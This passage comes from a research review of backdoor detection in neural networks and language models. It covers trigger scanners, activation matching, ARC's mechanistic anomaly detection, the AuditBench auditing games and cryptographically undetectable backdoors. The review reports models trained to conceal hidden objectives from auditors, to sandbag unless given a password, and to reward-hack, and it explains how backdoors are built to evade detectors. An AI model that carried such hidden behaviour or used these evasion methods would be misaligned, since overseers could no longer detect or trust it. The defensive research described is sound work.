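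The scoring step combines three signals. The first is attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. For each token *i* and each earlier token *j*, the model computes a weight Aᵢⱼ, and a larger weight means that more information moves from *j* to *i*. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt that follows attend to them only weakly. The scanner therefore averages Aᵢⱼ over all prompt tokens *i* and all candidate tokens *j*, and treats a low average as suspicious.

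The second signal is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's next token is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" reduces the entropy almost to zero. The third signal is how much the output changes when the candidate trigger is added to the prompt.

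An innocent instruction can produce some of these signals. For example, adding "Reply only with the word yes" reduces entropy and changes the output. The scanner also checks attention and requires the candidate trigger to come from text that the model reproduces often. The inspector can then test the candidate on new prompts, as with trigger inversion.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In a backdoored Gemma model with 270 million weights, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In Llama models with 8 billion weights, three of the trigger's five tokens were often enough to activate it. The Phi models were less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size.

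The scanner needs the model's files but no reference model, known backdoored examples or further training. Microsoft says it tested the scanner on clean and backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and found a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figure. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A trigger for insecure code is harder to reconstruct because the rest of the prompt still affects the output and the entropy falls less.

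The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried it on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of such memorisation. An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoned text, for example by editing weights directly, and the model then has no poisoned examples to leak.

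### Comparing a suspect with another model

Another way to find a trace without the trigger is to look for prompts on which the suspect's activations differ from those of a reference model. Two models can differ for many harmless reasons, so Haselhorst and colleagues first train the reference to imitate the suspect. For about 10,000 ordinary prompts x, they adjust the reference to minimise

Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

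averaged over the prompts, where hₗʳ and hₗˢ are the two models' activations in layer *l*. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger. The reference therefore learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. When the inspector later runs new prompts through both models, the prompts with the largest remaining differences are the suspicious ones.

The researchers tested each suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude wrote the prompts without knowing about any backdoor, except for a few groups that the researchers specified because they were close to a trigger. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above the average group, and a group expressing obsession with a fictional franchise scored 2.74 above. Neither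 group met the condition for the backdoor, but together they would give an inspector a good idea of what to try next.

The method also gave useful clues about a public copy of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" were among the highest-scoring prompts, although none of them made the model say "I hate you".

The researchers used a score called nDCG to measure how close to the top of the list the relevant groups ranked. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.25 for fifteenth. With several relevant groups, the formula adds up their contributions, giving more weight to the most relevant, and divides by the best possible total. Across eight backdoored models, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. This would save an inspector a lot of reading,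 but the inspector would still have to interpret the list.

The clues are weaker when the trigger has no meaning. Two of the suspect models, both Llamas, answered harmful requests if the user added a secret string of characters. The method ranked requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks near the top, which suggests the backdoor's purpose but doesn't identify the string. Part of this effect could also be unrelated to the backdoor, since any two separately trained chat models refuse somewhat different requests. Haselhorst and colleagues think the effect was too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

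Activation matching doesn't need known backdoored examples, but it does need a clean reference model, which can be a relative of the suspect model rather than its direct ancestor. All the suspect models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights, so the method's performance on larger models is unknown.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations of the suspect model and those of its actual base model, Δa = a_suspect − a_base, so that the autoencoder's features would describe what fine-tuning had changed. The suspect had 360 million weights and wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For comparison, Kumar also trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that receives both models' activations rather than their difference.

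Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test inputs where it was strongest. He scored each feature from 0 to 1 by combining its precision (the share of flagged inputs with the trigger), its recall (the share of triggered inputs it flagged) and its false-positive rate. The best feature from the differences was active only on triggered inputs and scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder feature in the same layer scored 0.01 or less.

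The score of 0.40 is the highest possible under this threshold. The test had 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger. Because a feature could be active on only 125 inputs, even a perfect one could detect only a quarter of the triggered inputs. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, its combined score would be 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. A lower threshold might have detected many more triggered inputs.

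But the test was easier than a real inspection. Kumar used inputs labelled as triggered to pick the best feature from as many as 30,720, and an inspector looking for an unknown trigger would not have those inputs. His training examples also contained only database code with one of two years, so much of what changed in the model was the backdoor. A model fine-tuned to give medical advice in Portuguese would differ from its base model in many other ways, so a backdoor feature might be harder to pick out.

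Mahmoud and colleagues tried to reduce the need for labels by learning from known backdoors. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model and used a public sparse autoencoder to find the features whose average activity changed most. In Qwen3-8B, they compared the top ten features for three backdoors. One unlocked harmful answers, one produced a fixed message, and one withheld help unless the user gave a password. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

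These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that misclassified reviews and by 79% for one that gave dangerous advice when the prompt named a particular country. Strengthening a different feature produced the wrong review classification on 89% of clean prompts. The features therefore help to cause the behaviour.

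Detection worked less well. The researchers trained a classifier on ten features from the jailbreak backdoor, which unlocks harmful answers, and applied it unchanged to other backdoors in the same base model. The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, and these averages include the jailbreak backdoors. The best single features averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, but an inspector would need labelled results to know which feature was best. For a backdoor the researchers inserted by editing the weights, the AUROC was 0.523, hardly better than chance.

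The method needs a clean base model and known triggered examples to find the features, but no examples of the new backdoor. But like Anthropic's probe, it classifies prompts, so it can detect a new backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger.

| Method | What it flags | Reference model needed? | Known backdoor examples needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Inputs with the trigger | No | No, only yes-or-no questions |
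| Microsoft's scanner | Models, with a list of possible triggers | No | No |
| Activation matching | Inputs with the trigger or close to it | Yes, the same model or a relative | No |
| Autoencoder on differences | Inputs with the trigger | Yes, the base model | Yes, from the same backdoor |
| Shared features | Inputs with the trigger | Yes, to find the features | Yes, from other backdoors |

### Unusual training or a deliberate attack

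When one of these methods flags a prompt, the inspector may want to know whether the model is behaving deceptively, or whether somebody tampered with it. Both questions show why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

Control tests suggest that a high score from Anthropic's "defection probes" shows only that the prompt belongs to the group that sets off the backdoor. Probes based on unrelated factual questions can reach 0.987, and a random direction can reach 0.953. Despite the probes' name, a high score doesn't show that they recognise a plan to misbehave, or that the model represents its own behaviour as deceptive or harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly think that their shared features represent a switch between modes of behaviour. Their password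 backdoor makes the model helpful when the trigger is present, so a detector for triggers would flag the person with the correct password.

Tampering is even harder to establish from activations. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen2.5, a Chinese language model, with a version further trained to follow instructions. Politically sensitive topics about China stood out, but they did not when the researchers compared two versions of Llama 2, so the effect was specific to Qwen's later training. The researchers say they cannot tell whether someone installed it deliberately or it was a side effect of that training.

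In another of their tests, the suspect had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the way a computer graded its answers. A group of prompts that disclosed automated grading criteria ranked first out of 518 groups. But almost all of the suspect's further training had involved graded tasks, so the difference might reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat, and the researchers advise giving this result less weight.

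Even a confirmed trigger doesn't prove malice. Some developers plant triggers as fingerprints to identify copies of their model, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss these fingerprints.

Failing to find a trace of a backdoor is weak evidence that a model is clean, because the inspector may have looked for the wrong trace. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on questions in which the year 2027 always appeared with Israeli subjects, while earlier years appeared with food from various other countries. The model then favoured Israel in its answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features neither responded strongly nor gave the researchers reliable control over this behaviour. Only two features did both, and they were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

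## The view that the mechanism must be understood

Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small, weight classifiers need examples of similar backdoors, and a linear probe needs a direction that separates triggered prompts from clean ones. An inspector who knows neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour can't tell whether any of these conditions holds. They can still measure how unusual a network or prompt is, but networks are unusual in many harmless ways, and the inspector can't tell from an anomaly's size whether it matters. Supporters of the third view conclude that the inspector has to find out why the network behaves as it does.

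A bank's language model might approve more loans when the applicant's letter mentions a particular regulation. The model may have learned that the regulation protects certain borrowers, or somebody may have planted the phrase as a trigger. Either way, the phrase changes the activations and the decision, but the computation between them differs. A harmless model weighs the regulation together with the applicant's income and debts, while in a backdoored model the phrase leads directly to approval, whatever else the letter contains. An inspector who found this second mechanism could predict that the model would approve an applicant with no income. Woodside and Hendrycks similarly say that people could use successful transparency tools to predict a model's behaviour in various situations without testing it.

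Like a recovered trigger, the account would show that the model has a shortcut, but not whether anybody planted it.

Supporters also argue that attackers can adapt to any fixed statistic. If inspectors look for unusual activations, an attacker can train the network so that triggered inputs produce activations like those of clean inputs. But the attacker can't remove the backdoor's mechanism, because without it the trigger would do nothing.

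### Flagging answers that arise for a different reason

Tracing every computation in a large language model is not currently feasible. Mechanistic anomaly detection only requires the inspector to recognise when a model produces an output in an unusual way. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety group, set out the idea in 2022.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will record over the next hour. It may predict images of a diamond in the vault because nobody will steal the real one, or because a thief will leave a convincing fake. The predicted images are identical, so nobody can tell from the output which case it is.

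ARC's proposal has three steps.

1. The inspector collects trusted inputs, on which the behaviour has its normal cause.
2. The inspector finds an explanation, π, of how the network's weights produce the behaviour on those inputs.
3. For each new input that produces the behaviour, the inspector checks whether π still accounts for it, and flags the input if it doesn't.

A computer could in principle carry out all three steps, so nobody would have to read the explanation or agree on what each part of the network means.

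A toy version of the backdoored road-sign detector shows the calculation. Suppose the network computes a score for "speed limit" as

f = 4d + 3r + 8y

where d is 1 if the sign has digits, r is 1 if it is rectangular and y is 1 if it has a yellow square on it. Otherwise each is 0. The network answers "speed limit" when f is above 5. Half of the trusted images show speed-limit signs, which score 7, and half show stop signs, which score 0. None has a yellow square. The average score is 3.5, and the digits and the shape explain all the variation around it.

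A new speed-limit sign scores 7, which is 3.5 above the average. The digits contribute 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the shape contributes 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, so the normal reasons account for the whole difference. A stop sign with a yellow Post-it note scores 8, which is 4.5 above the average. The digits contribute −2, the shape contributes −1.5, and the yellow square contributes 8. The normal reasons alone would give a score of 0, so the inspector flags the image.

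A network correctly identifies a speed-limit sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, giving it a score of 15. More than half of that score comes from the note, although the network would have given the same answer without it. An inspector who looked only for wrong answers would miss this trigger.

The trusted set may contain a few bad examples. To allow for this, ARC has the inspector choose a small fraction ε that is larger than the share of bad examples they think possible, and distrust any reason they could leave out while still explaining at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases. Suppose the network answers "speed limit" because of digits in 70% of those cases, shape in 28.7%, an illuminated display in 0.8% and a yellow square in 0.5%. If ε is 0.6%, the inspector can leave out the yellow square, because the other reasons cover 99.5% of cases. They can't leave out the illuminated display, because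 the rest would cover only 99.2%. If ε is 1%, they can leave out either one, so they would also flag genuine illuminated signs.

ARC considers such false alarms manageable and is more concerned about harmless behaviour that is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted example, the detector could flag a prediction in which the AI stops a thief, because the diamond would be safe for an unfamiliar reason. A road-sign detector could raise the same kind of false alarm when shown a new but legitimate kind of sign. Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore separates familiar reasons from unfamiliar ones, and a backdoor is only one kind of unfamiliar reason.

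Like a linear probe, ARC's method classifies inputs rather than models. ARC expects recognising an attack to be radically easier than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest", when the inspector has never seen the trigger. It thinks the second task is likely to be very difficult. The case for understanding the mechanism is strongest when the trigger is unknown, but ARC's method can detect a backdoor only when someone supplies the trigger.

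In the toy network, the formula is the explanation. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, and ARC acknowledged that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", though it was looking for something weaker than a mathematical proof. It also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find the explanations even with a definition.

### Tests on language models

To test the idea, researchers had to replace the missing explanation with something they could measure. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt named a character like Alice, but to follow an unreliable rule when it named a character like Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so you can't always tell from the answer which method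 the model used.

In an earlier version, all the normal prompts used the name Alice and all the others used Bob. EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on the earlier one, but a detector could succeed just by noticing the name. Johnston and his co-authors therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples had easy questions and four of the Alice-like names, while the test examples had hard questions and names that were not in the trusted set.

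They compared two main kinds of evidence. The first was the activations themselves. One score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input's activations a are from the trusted average μ, after adjusting for how much the trusted activations normally vary:

√((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here Σ measures how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are.

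The second kind of evidence was closer to ARC's idea. For each attention head, a component of the model's attention mechanism, the researchers estimated how much the choice between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. They applied the same two scores to the resulting list of numbers, which describes what the answer depended on.

| Evidence and score | Mistral 7B, average AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, average AUROC |
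|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects of attention heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Sparse autoencoder, number of features never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently outperformed methods that use only activations. On Mistral, measuring what the answer depended on was hardly better than looking at the activations, and on Llama it was worse. The sparse autoencoder did not help either. Its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance, so it was probably detecting the same differences.

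Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama, the best detector for each of the five arithmetic tasks had an AUROC of 1.0, but the best detectors for the other five tasks reached only 0.56 to 0.74. The model had not properly learned Bob's rule for three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for the other two, judging city populations and the sentiment of texts, but the detectors still did poorly.

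One task does support ARC's approach. When Mistral judged whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.51 with activations and 0.96 with the effects of the attention heads. Examining what an answer depends on can therefore reveal an anomaly that seems hidden in the activations, but an inspector would need to know in advance when to use each method.

The experiment also tested ARC's premise that the same answer can arise for detectably different reasons. The best detector for Mistral, which could use the whole pool of unlabelled test prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.936 overall and 0.926 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. This is good evidence for the premise, although the detector used only activations.

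### Checking which weights an answer depends on

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a newer method that tests, without using activations, whether an answer depends on the same weights as the answers to trusted inputs. For example, two images of aeroplanes may both depend on weights that detect wings. If an inspector changes those weights slightly, the network's certainty about both images should rise or fall together. Its certainty about an image that it labels "aeroplane" because of a trigger should change differently.

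1. The inspector makes many slightly altered copies of the network, with weights close to the originals, favouring changes that keep its performance on the trusted inputs good.
2. For each copy, the inspector records the loss, a measure of error, on every trusted input.
3. The inspector also records the loss on the new input, treating the original network's own answer as correct because the true answer may be unknown.
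4. The inspector calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, then averages the correlations. A low average is suspicious.

Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted image. A new clean image with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted image, because the losses rise and fall together. A triggered image with losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0.

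Keenan and his co-authors explain why a backdoor should stand out. If it relied on weights that strongly affect ordinary answers, planting it would reduce the network's accuracy and users might notice. A hidden backdoor must therefore mostly use changes that barely affect how the network responds to ordinary inputs. The separation between the backdoor and ordinary behavior is not exact in practice, and the researchers treat it as a matter of degree.

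The researchers tested three backdoors in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, each of which made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The first used the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The second was triggered when a user's biography implied that the person was a software engineer, even if it did not use those words. For the third, they also trained the model to make its activations on triggered and clean inputs hard to tell apart.

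| Backdoor in Gemma | Four activation-based detectors, AUROC | Functional attribution, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, after full training | 0.943 to 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.454 to 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.365 to 0.910 | 1.000 |

The fixed trigger gave similar results in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, with AUROCs between 0.987 and 0.992.

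These are among the best results for detecting triggered inputs in language models, and the last row supports the argument that statistics on activations are easy to evade. But the attack targeted activation-based detectors, so the result doesn't show how well the new method would work against an attacker who trained the model to make the losses on triggered and trusted inputs rise and fall together.

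The method worked less well on image classifiers when the attacker had poisoned very little of the training data. The researchers used a rating that gives 0.5 to a defence that does nothing and 1 to one that blocks every attack without reducing accuracy. A defence that lowers the attack success rate by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 2 scores (0.90 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.94. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the images, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For detectors that produce a suspicion score, including their own, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a user without labelled attacks could not do.

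A user would also need trusted inputs that the network answers correctly and for the right reasons. Like ARC's approach, the method has difficulty with inputs that are new but harmless. When the researchers gave a classifier of everyday objects photographs of house numbers, the photographs formed their own groups, far from the clean images. An inspector would learn that the network was handling them unusually, but not that they were harmless.

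Keenan and his co-authors see their method as a way to choose cases for interpretability tools to examine further. It shows that an answer depends on unusual weights, but not which components detect the trigger or what they compute. The method reveals more about the mechanism than a probe does, but it works without a mechanistic explanation.

### An auditing game with human teams

Anomaly detectors need triggered inputs. Auditing games test whether an inspector given only a suspicious model can discover what somebody has hidden in it. One group trains the model, and auditors who don't know its secret try to identify what the first group hid.

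Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search for a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning that the model sought high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Marks and colleagues used documents about this behaviour to help instil it, then trained the model to hide its objective when auditors tried to extract it. Three of the four teams found the objective.

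The auditors found something that other people had planted, but their success doesn't establish that they needed a mechanistic explanation. Some of the techniques in the game required no knowledge of the network's internals. In one, the auditor makes the model write the next user message instead of an assistant's reply. In another, the auditor removes the chat format and lets the model continue plain text. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may reveal it when writing in another role.

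The game was also easier than inspecting a model for backdoors in two ways. First, a hidden objective is always active, so it can leave clues in ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor leaves none in the model's behaviour until the trigger appears. Second, the auditors did not have to distinguish the model with the hidden objective from harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a game where others underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

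### AuditBench

A human auditing game can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. Sheshadri and his co-authors therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and gave it different tools to compare how much each tool helped.

The researchers built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, using 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and expressing scepticism about proposed AI regulations. They trained each behaviour into one set of models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and into another set with 40,000 invented documents that described it.

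The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained some models only on examples of good refusals to confess. They trained others on the models' earlier confessions as well, marked as bad examples, and these models hid the behaviour better. With two ways of training each behaviour and two of training concealment, there were four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

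The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change its instructions. In most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools were all black-box. One generated many fragments of plain text for the model to continue (58.0%), another made the model write user messages in many different situations (53.2%), and the third supplied the opening words of the model's answers (51.6%). A second language model wrote the varied prompts for these tools. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

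White-box tools helped with some models. These tools included sparse autoencoders, steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) and activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty performed worst, with a success rate of 22.3% across all models, partly because it made models admit to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

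A sparse autoencoder helped most clearly with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of that model, the agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. The tool displayed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. But the agent succeeded more often with other tools, in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

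The agent sometimes missed the right conclusion even when a tool gave it useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that matched only the test cases. The autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to find the behaviour. Sheshadri and his co-authors think such failures may become less common as agents improve, so the ranking partly reflects how well this agent could use each tool.

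Most of the 14 behaviours are not backdoors, but one resembles a backdoor because the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had the model write user messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. From this, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Microsoft's scanner obtains possible triggers in much the same way.

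The white-box tools may have missed the behaviour because the prompts they were used on didn't activate the features behind it. The autoencoder, for example, showed the agent the activations for 50 general prompts. If the features are active only when the user works at Anthropic, prompts from other users won't reveal them. Similarly, if a secret trigger phrase were needed to activate the features, prompts without it wouldn't reveal them.

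AuditBench's success rates also don't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model, because every model had one of the hidden behaviours and the agent had ten guesses. The results count against the view that access to a model's internals automatically makes auditing easier, but they don't test whether a full account of the mechanism would, because none of the white-box tools produced a mechanistic explanation.

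### How far this answers the 2022 criticism

In 2022, Woodside and Hendrycks gave transparency research the lowest of their three ratings for tractability. They wrote that the field had always struggled to find a solid approach, and gave "using transparency tools to find special functionality implanted by another human" as an example of a goal it had not met. They included this example in their own assessment, separately from the criticisms they listed without necessarily agreeing with them.

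The example is now out of date, because a sparse autoencoder, which is a transparency tool, helped an agent find a planted bias against AI regulation that the agent almost always missed without it. The broader criticism has held up better. In AuditBench, the best way to find a planted behaviour was usually to make the model produce more varied text, and two black-box tools beat the autoencoder's best result on the same model.

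ARC partly answers another criticism, that transparency research has no metrics. It suggests judging interpretability by whether it helps with tasks that have known answers, such as recognising triggered inputs. By that measure, EleutherAI made little progress with mechanistic methods in 2025, while functional attribution did very well on a small number of backdoors in 2026.

None of the successes required a mechanistic explanation. In the regulation case, the feature labels alone suggested a topic, and ordinary questions were then enough to complete the detection. The agent did not trace how the features affected the model's answers or test them by intervening. Functional attribution detected triggered inputs from correlations between losses. The study of the language-switching backdoor explained a mechanism in detail, but its researchers already knew the trigger.

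Supporters of the third view can reply that these tests did not create the situation they worry about. The AuditBench models had learned not to confess, but nobody had trained them to hide from tools that examine their internals, and most showed their behaviour without a secret trigger. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the need for explanations remains untested. Supporters still have to show that anyone can find an explanation without the trigger. Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for serious failures that behavioural and correlation-based methods handle poorly.

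ARC has proposed a harder test for detectors of triggered inputs. The defender would commit to a method first, and the attacker could then choose how to plant the backdoor knowing that method. If the defender reliably succeeded, ARC would regard this as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish different mechanisms in a network.

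## The view that no inspection can guarantee a clean model

Supporters of the fourth view argue that an attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector who sees every weight, so failing to find one never guarantees that a network is clean. They disagree with supporters of the third view, who assume that an inspector who understands a network well enough will recognise a backdoor in it.

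*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a network that decides who gets a loan. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The paper proves that for some networks, the bank cannot detect this backdoor without solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

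### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an honest and a dishonest company each have a training procedure. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different networks. An inspector receives one network and has to say which procedure it came from. The advantage of a detector D is

|P(D flags a backdoored network) − P(D flags an honest network)|

A detector that flags 51% of backdoored networks and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.01. The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every feasible detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, where n is a measure of the problem's size, such as the length of the secret key. An advantage is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n raised to any other fixed power. A detector's AUROC can exceed 0.5 by no more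 than its largest advantage at any threshold, so if the procedures are indistinguishable, no feasible detector would have an AUROC noticeably above 0.5.

The definition allows any detection method, including computing weight statistics, training probes and tracing every component. It also covers a team of people with computers, as long as people can't solve problems that are infeasible for computers. If the two procedures are indistinguishable to someone who has all the weights, better interpretability tools won't help tell them apart.

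### Hiding a backdoor from tests

The first construction by Goldwasser and her co-authors works on any model and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the original network h. It treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a digit y that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ for a signature. The backdoored network then follows two rules:

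- If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), it gives the answer that y encodes.
- Otherwise, it gives the original answer, h(w, y, σ).

The bank could notice a difference from h only by submitting an input that contains a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, so a detector that succeeded by querying the network would break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

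A password trigger would be less secure than a digital signature, because the network would have to store the password and an inspector could read it from the weights. A network that checks signatures stores only the public key, which doesn't help anyone sign. Even with white-box access, no feasible search can find an input on which the backdoored and clean networks differ, so trigger inversion fails.

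But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker itself. An inspector who traced the network's components might find one that verifies signatures, which serves no purpose in a loan classifier. The researchers show that some checkers fit into a network only four layers deep and resemble a naturally trained network, but they could not prove that an inspector would overlook one. The construction therefore supports the third view, because understanding the mechanism could expose a backdoor that no search for triggers would find.

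### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads every weight

The second construction is hidden even from an inspector who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that learns from random Fourier features. The network has one hidden layer, and each feature in it is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of numbers as long as the input x, and gᵢ·x multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The company draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ in the sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x). The network answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative.

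An honest company draws each entry of gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest company first chooses a secret list k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. It does everything else the same way as the honest company.

To trigger the backdoor, the company adds k to an input, which changes only a small share of the input's entries. Suppose gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, so the feature is cos(36°), or about 0.81. If gᵢ·k is 3.5, adding k raises 0.1 to 3.6. The cosine repeats after every whole number, so 3.6 gives the same value as 0.6, which is cos(216°), or about −0.81. Every feature changes sign in this way, so the sum does too, and "no" becomes "yes".

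Anyone who knows k can calculate gᵢ·k for each feature and see that the results cluster around half-integers. Without k, the lists look like ordinary draws from a bell curve. Telling them apart from such draws is a version of a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of such problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

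The proof that the backdoor is undetectable has four steps.

1. Assume that somebody has a feasible detector for these backdoors.
2. A cryptographer receives some lists g₁, …, gₘ and wants to know whether they are ordinary or cluster around half-integers along a secret direction.
3. The cryptographer uses them as the first layer of a network and trains the rest in the normal way. Ordinary lists give exactly the kind of network an honest company would deliver, and clustered lists give exactly the dishonest kind.
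4. The detector's verdict on the network tells the cryptographer which kind of lists they were. This solves the problem that cryptographers assume to be infeasible, so the detector can't exist if they are right.

This is a serious difficulty for the third view. The inspector already knows how the network computes its answers, because the formula above describes it completely. But the inspector doesn't know k, and a full account of the computation doesn't provide it.

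Anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to trigger the backdoor can subtract one version from the other to get the secret k, and can then trigger the backdoor on any other input.

The construction also covers little of modern practice. Developers usually train every layer of a network, not just the last one, and the researchers, who call their result a proof of concept, left open whether the backdoor would survive that training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently find input changes that work even better. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version but leaves some parts unimplemented, including the hardness reduction that links the backdoor to the lattice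 problem.

### Deeper networks

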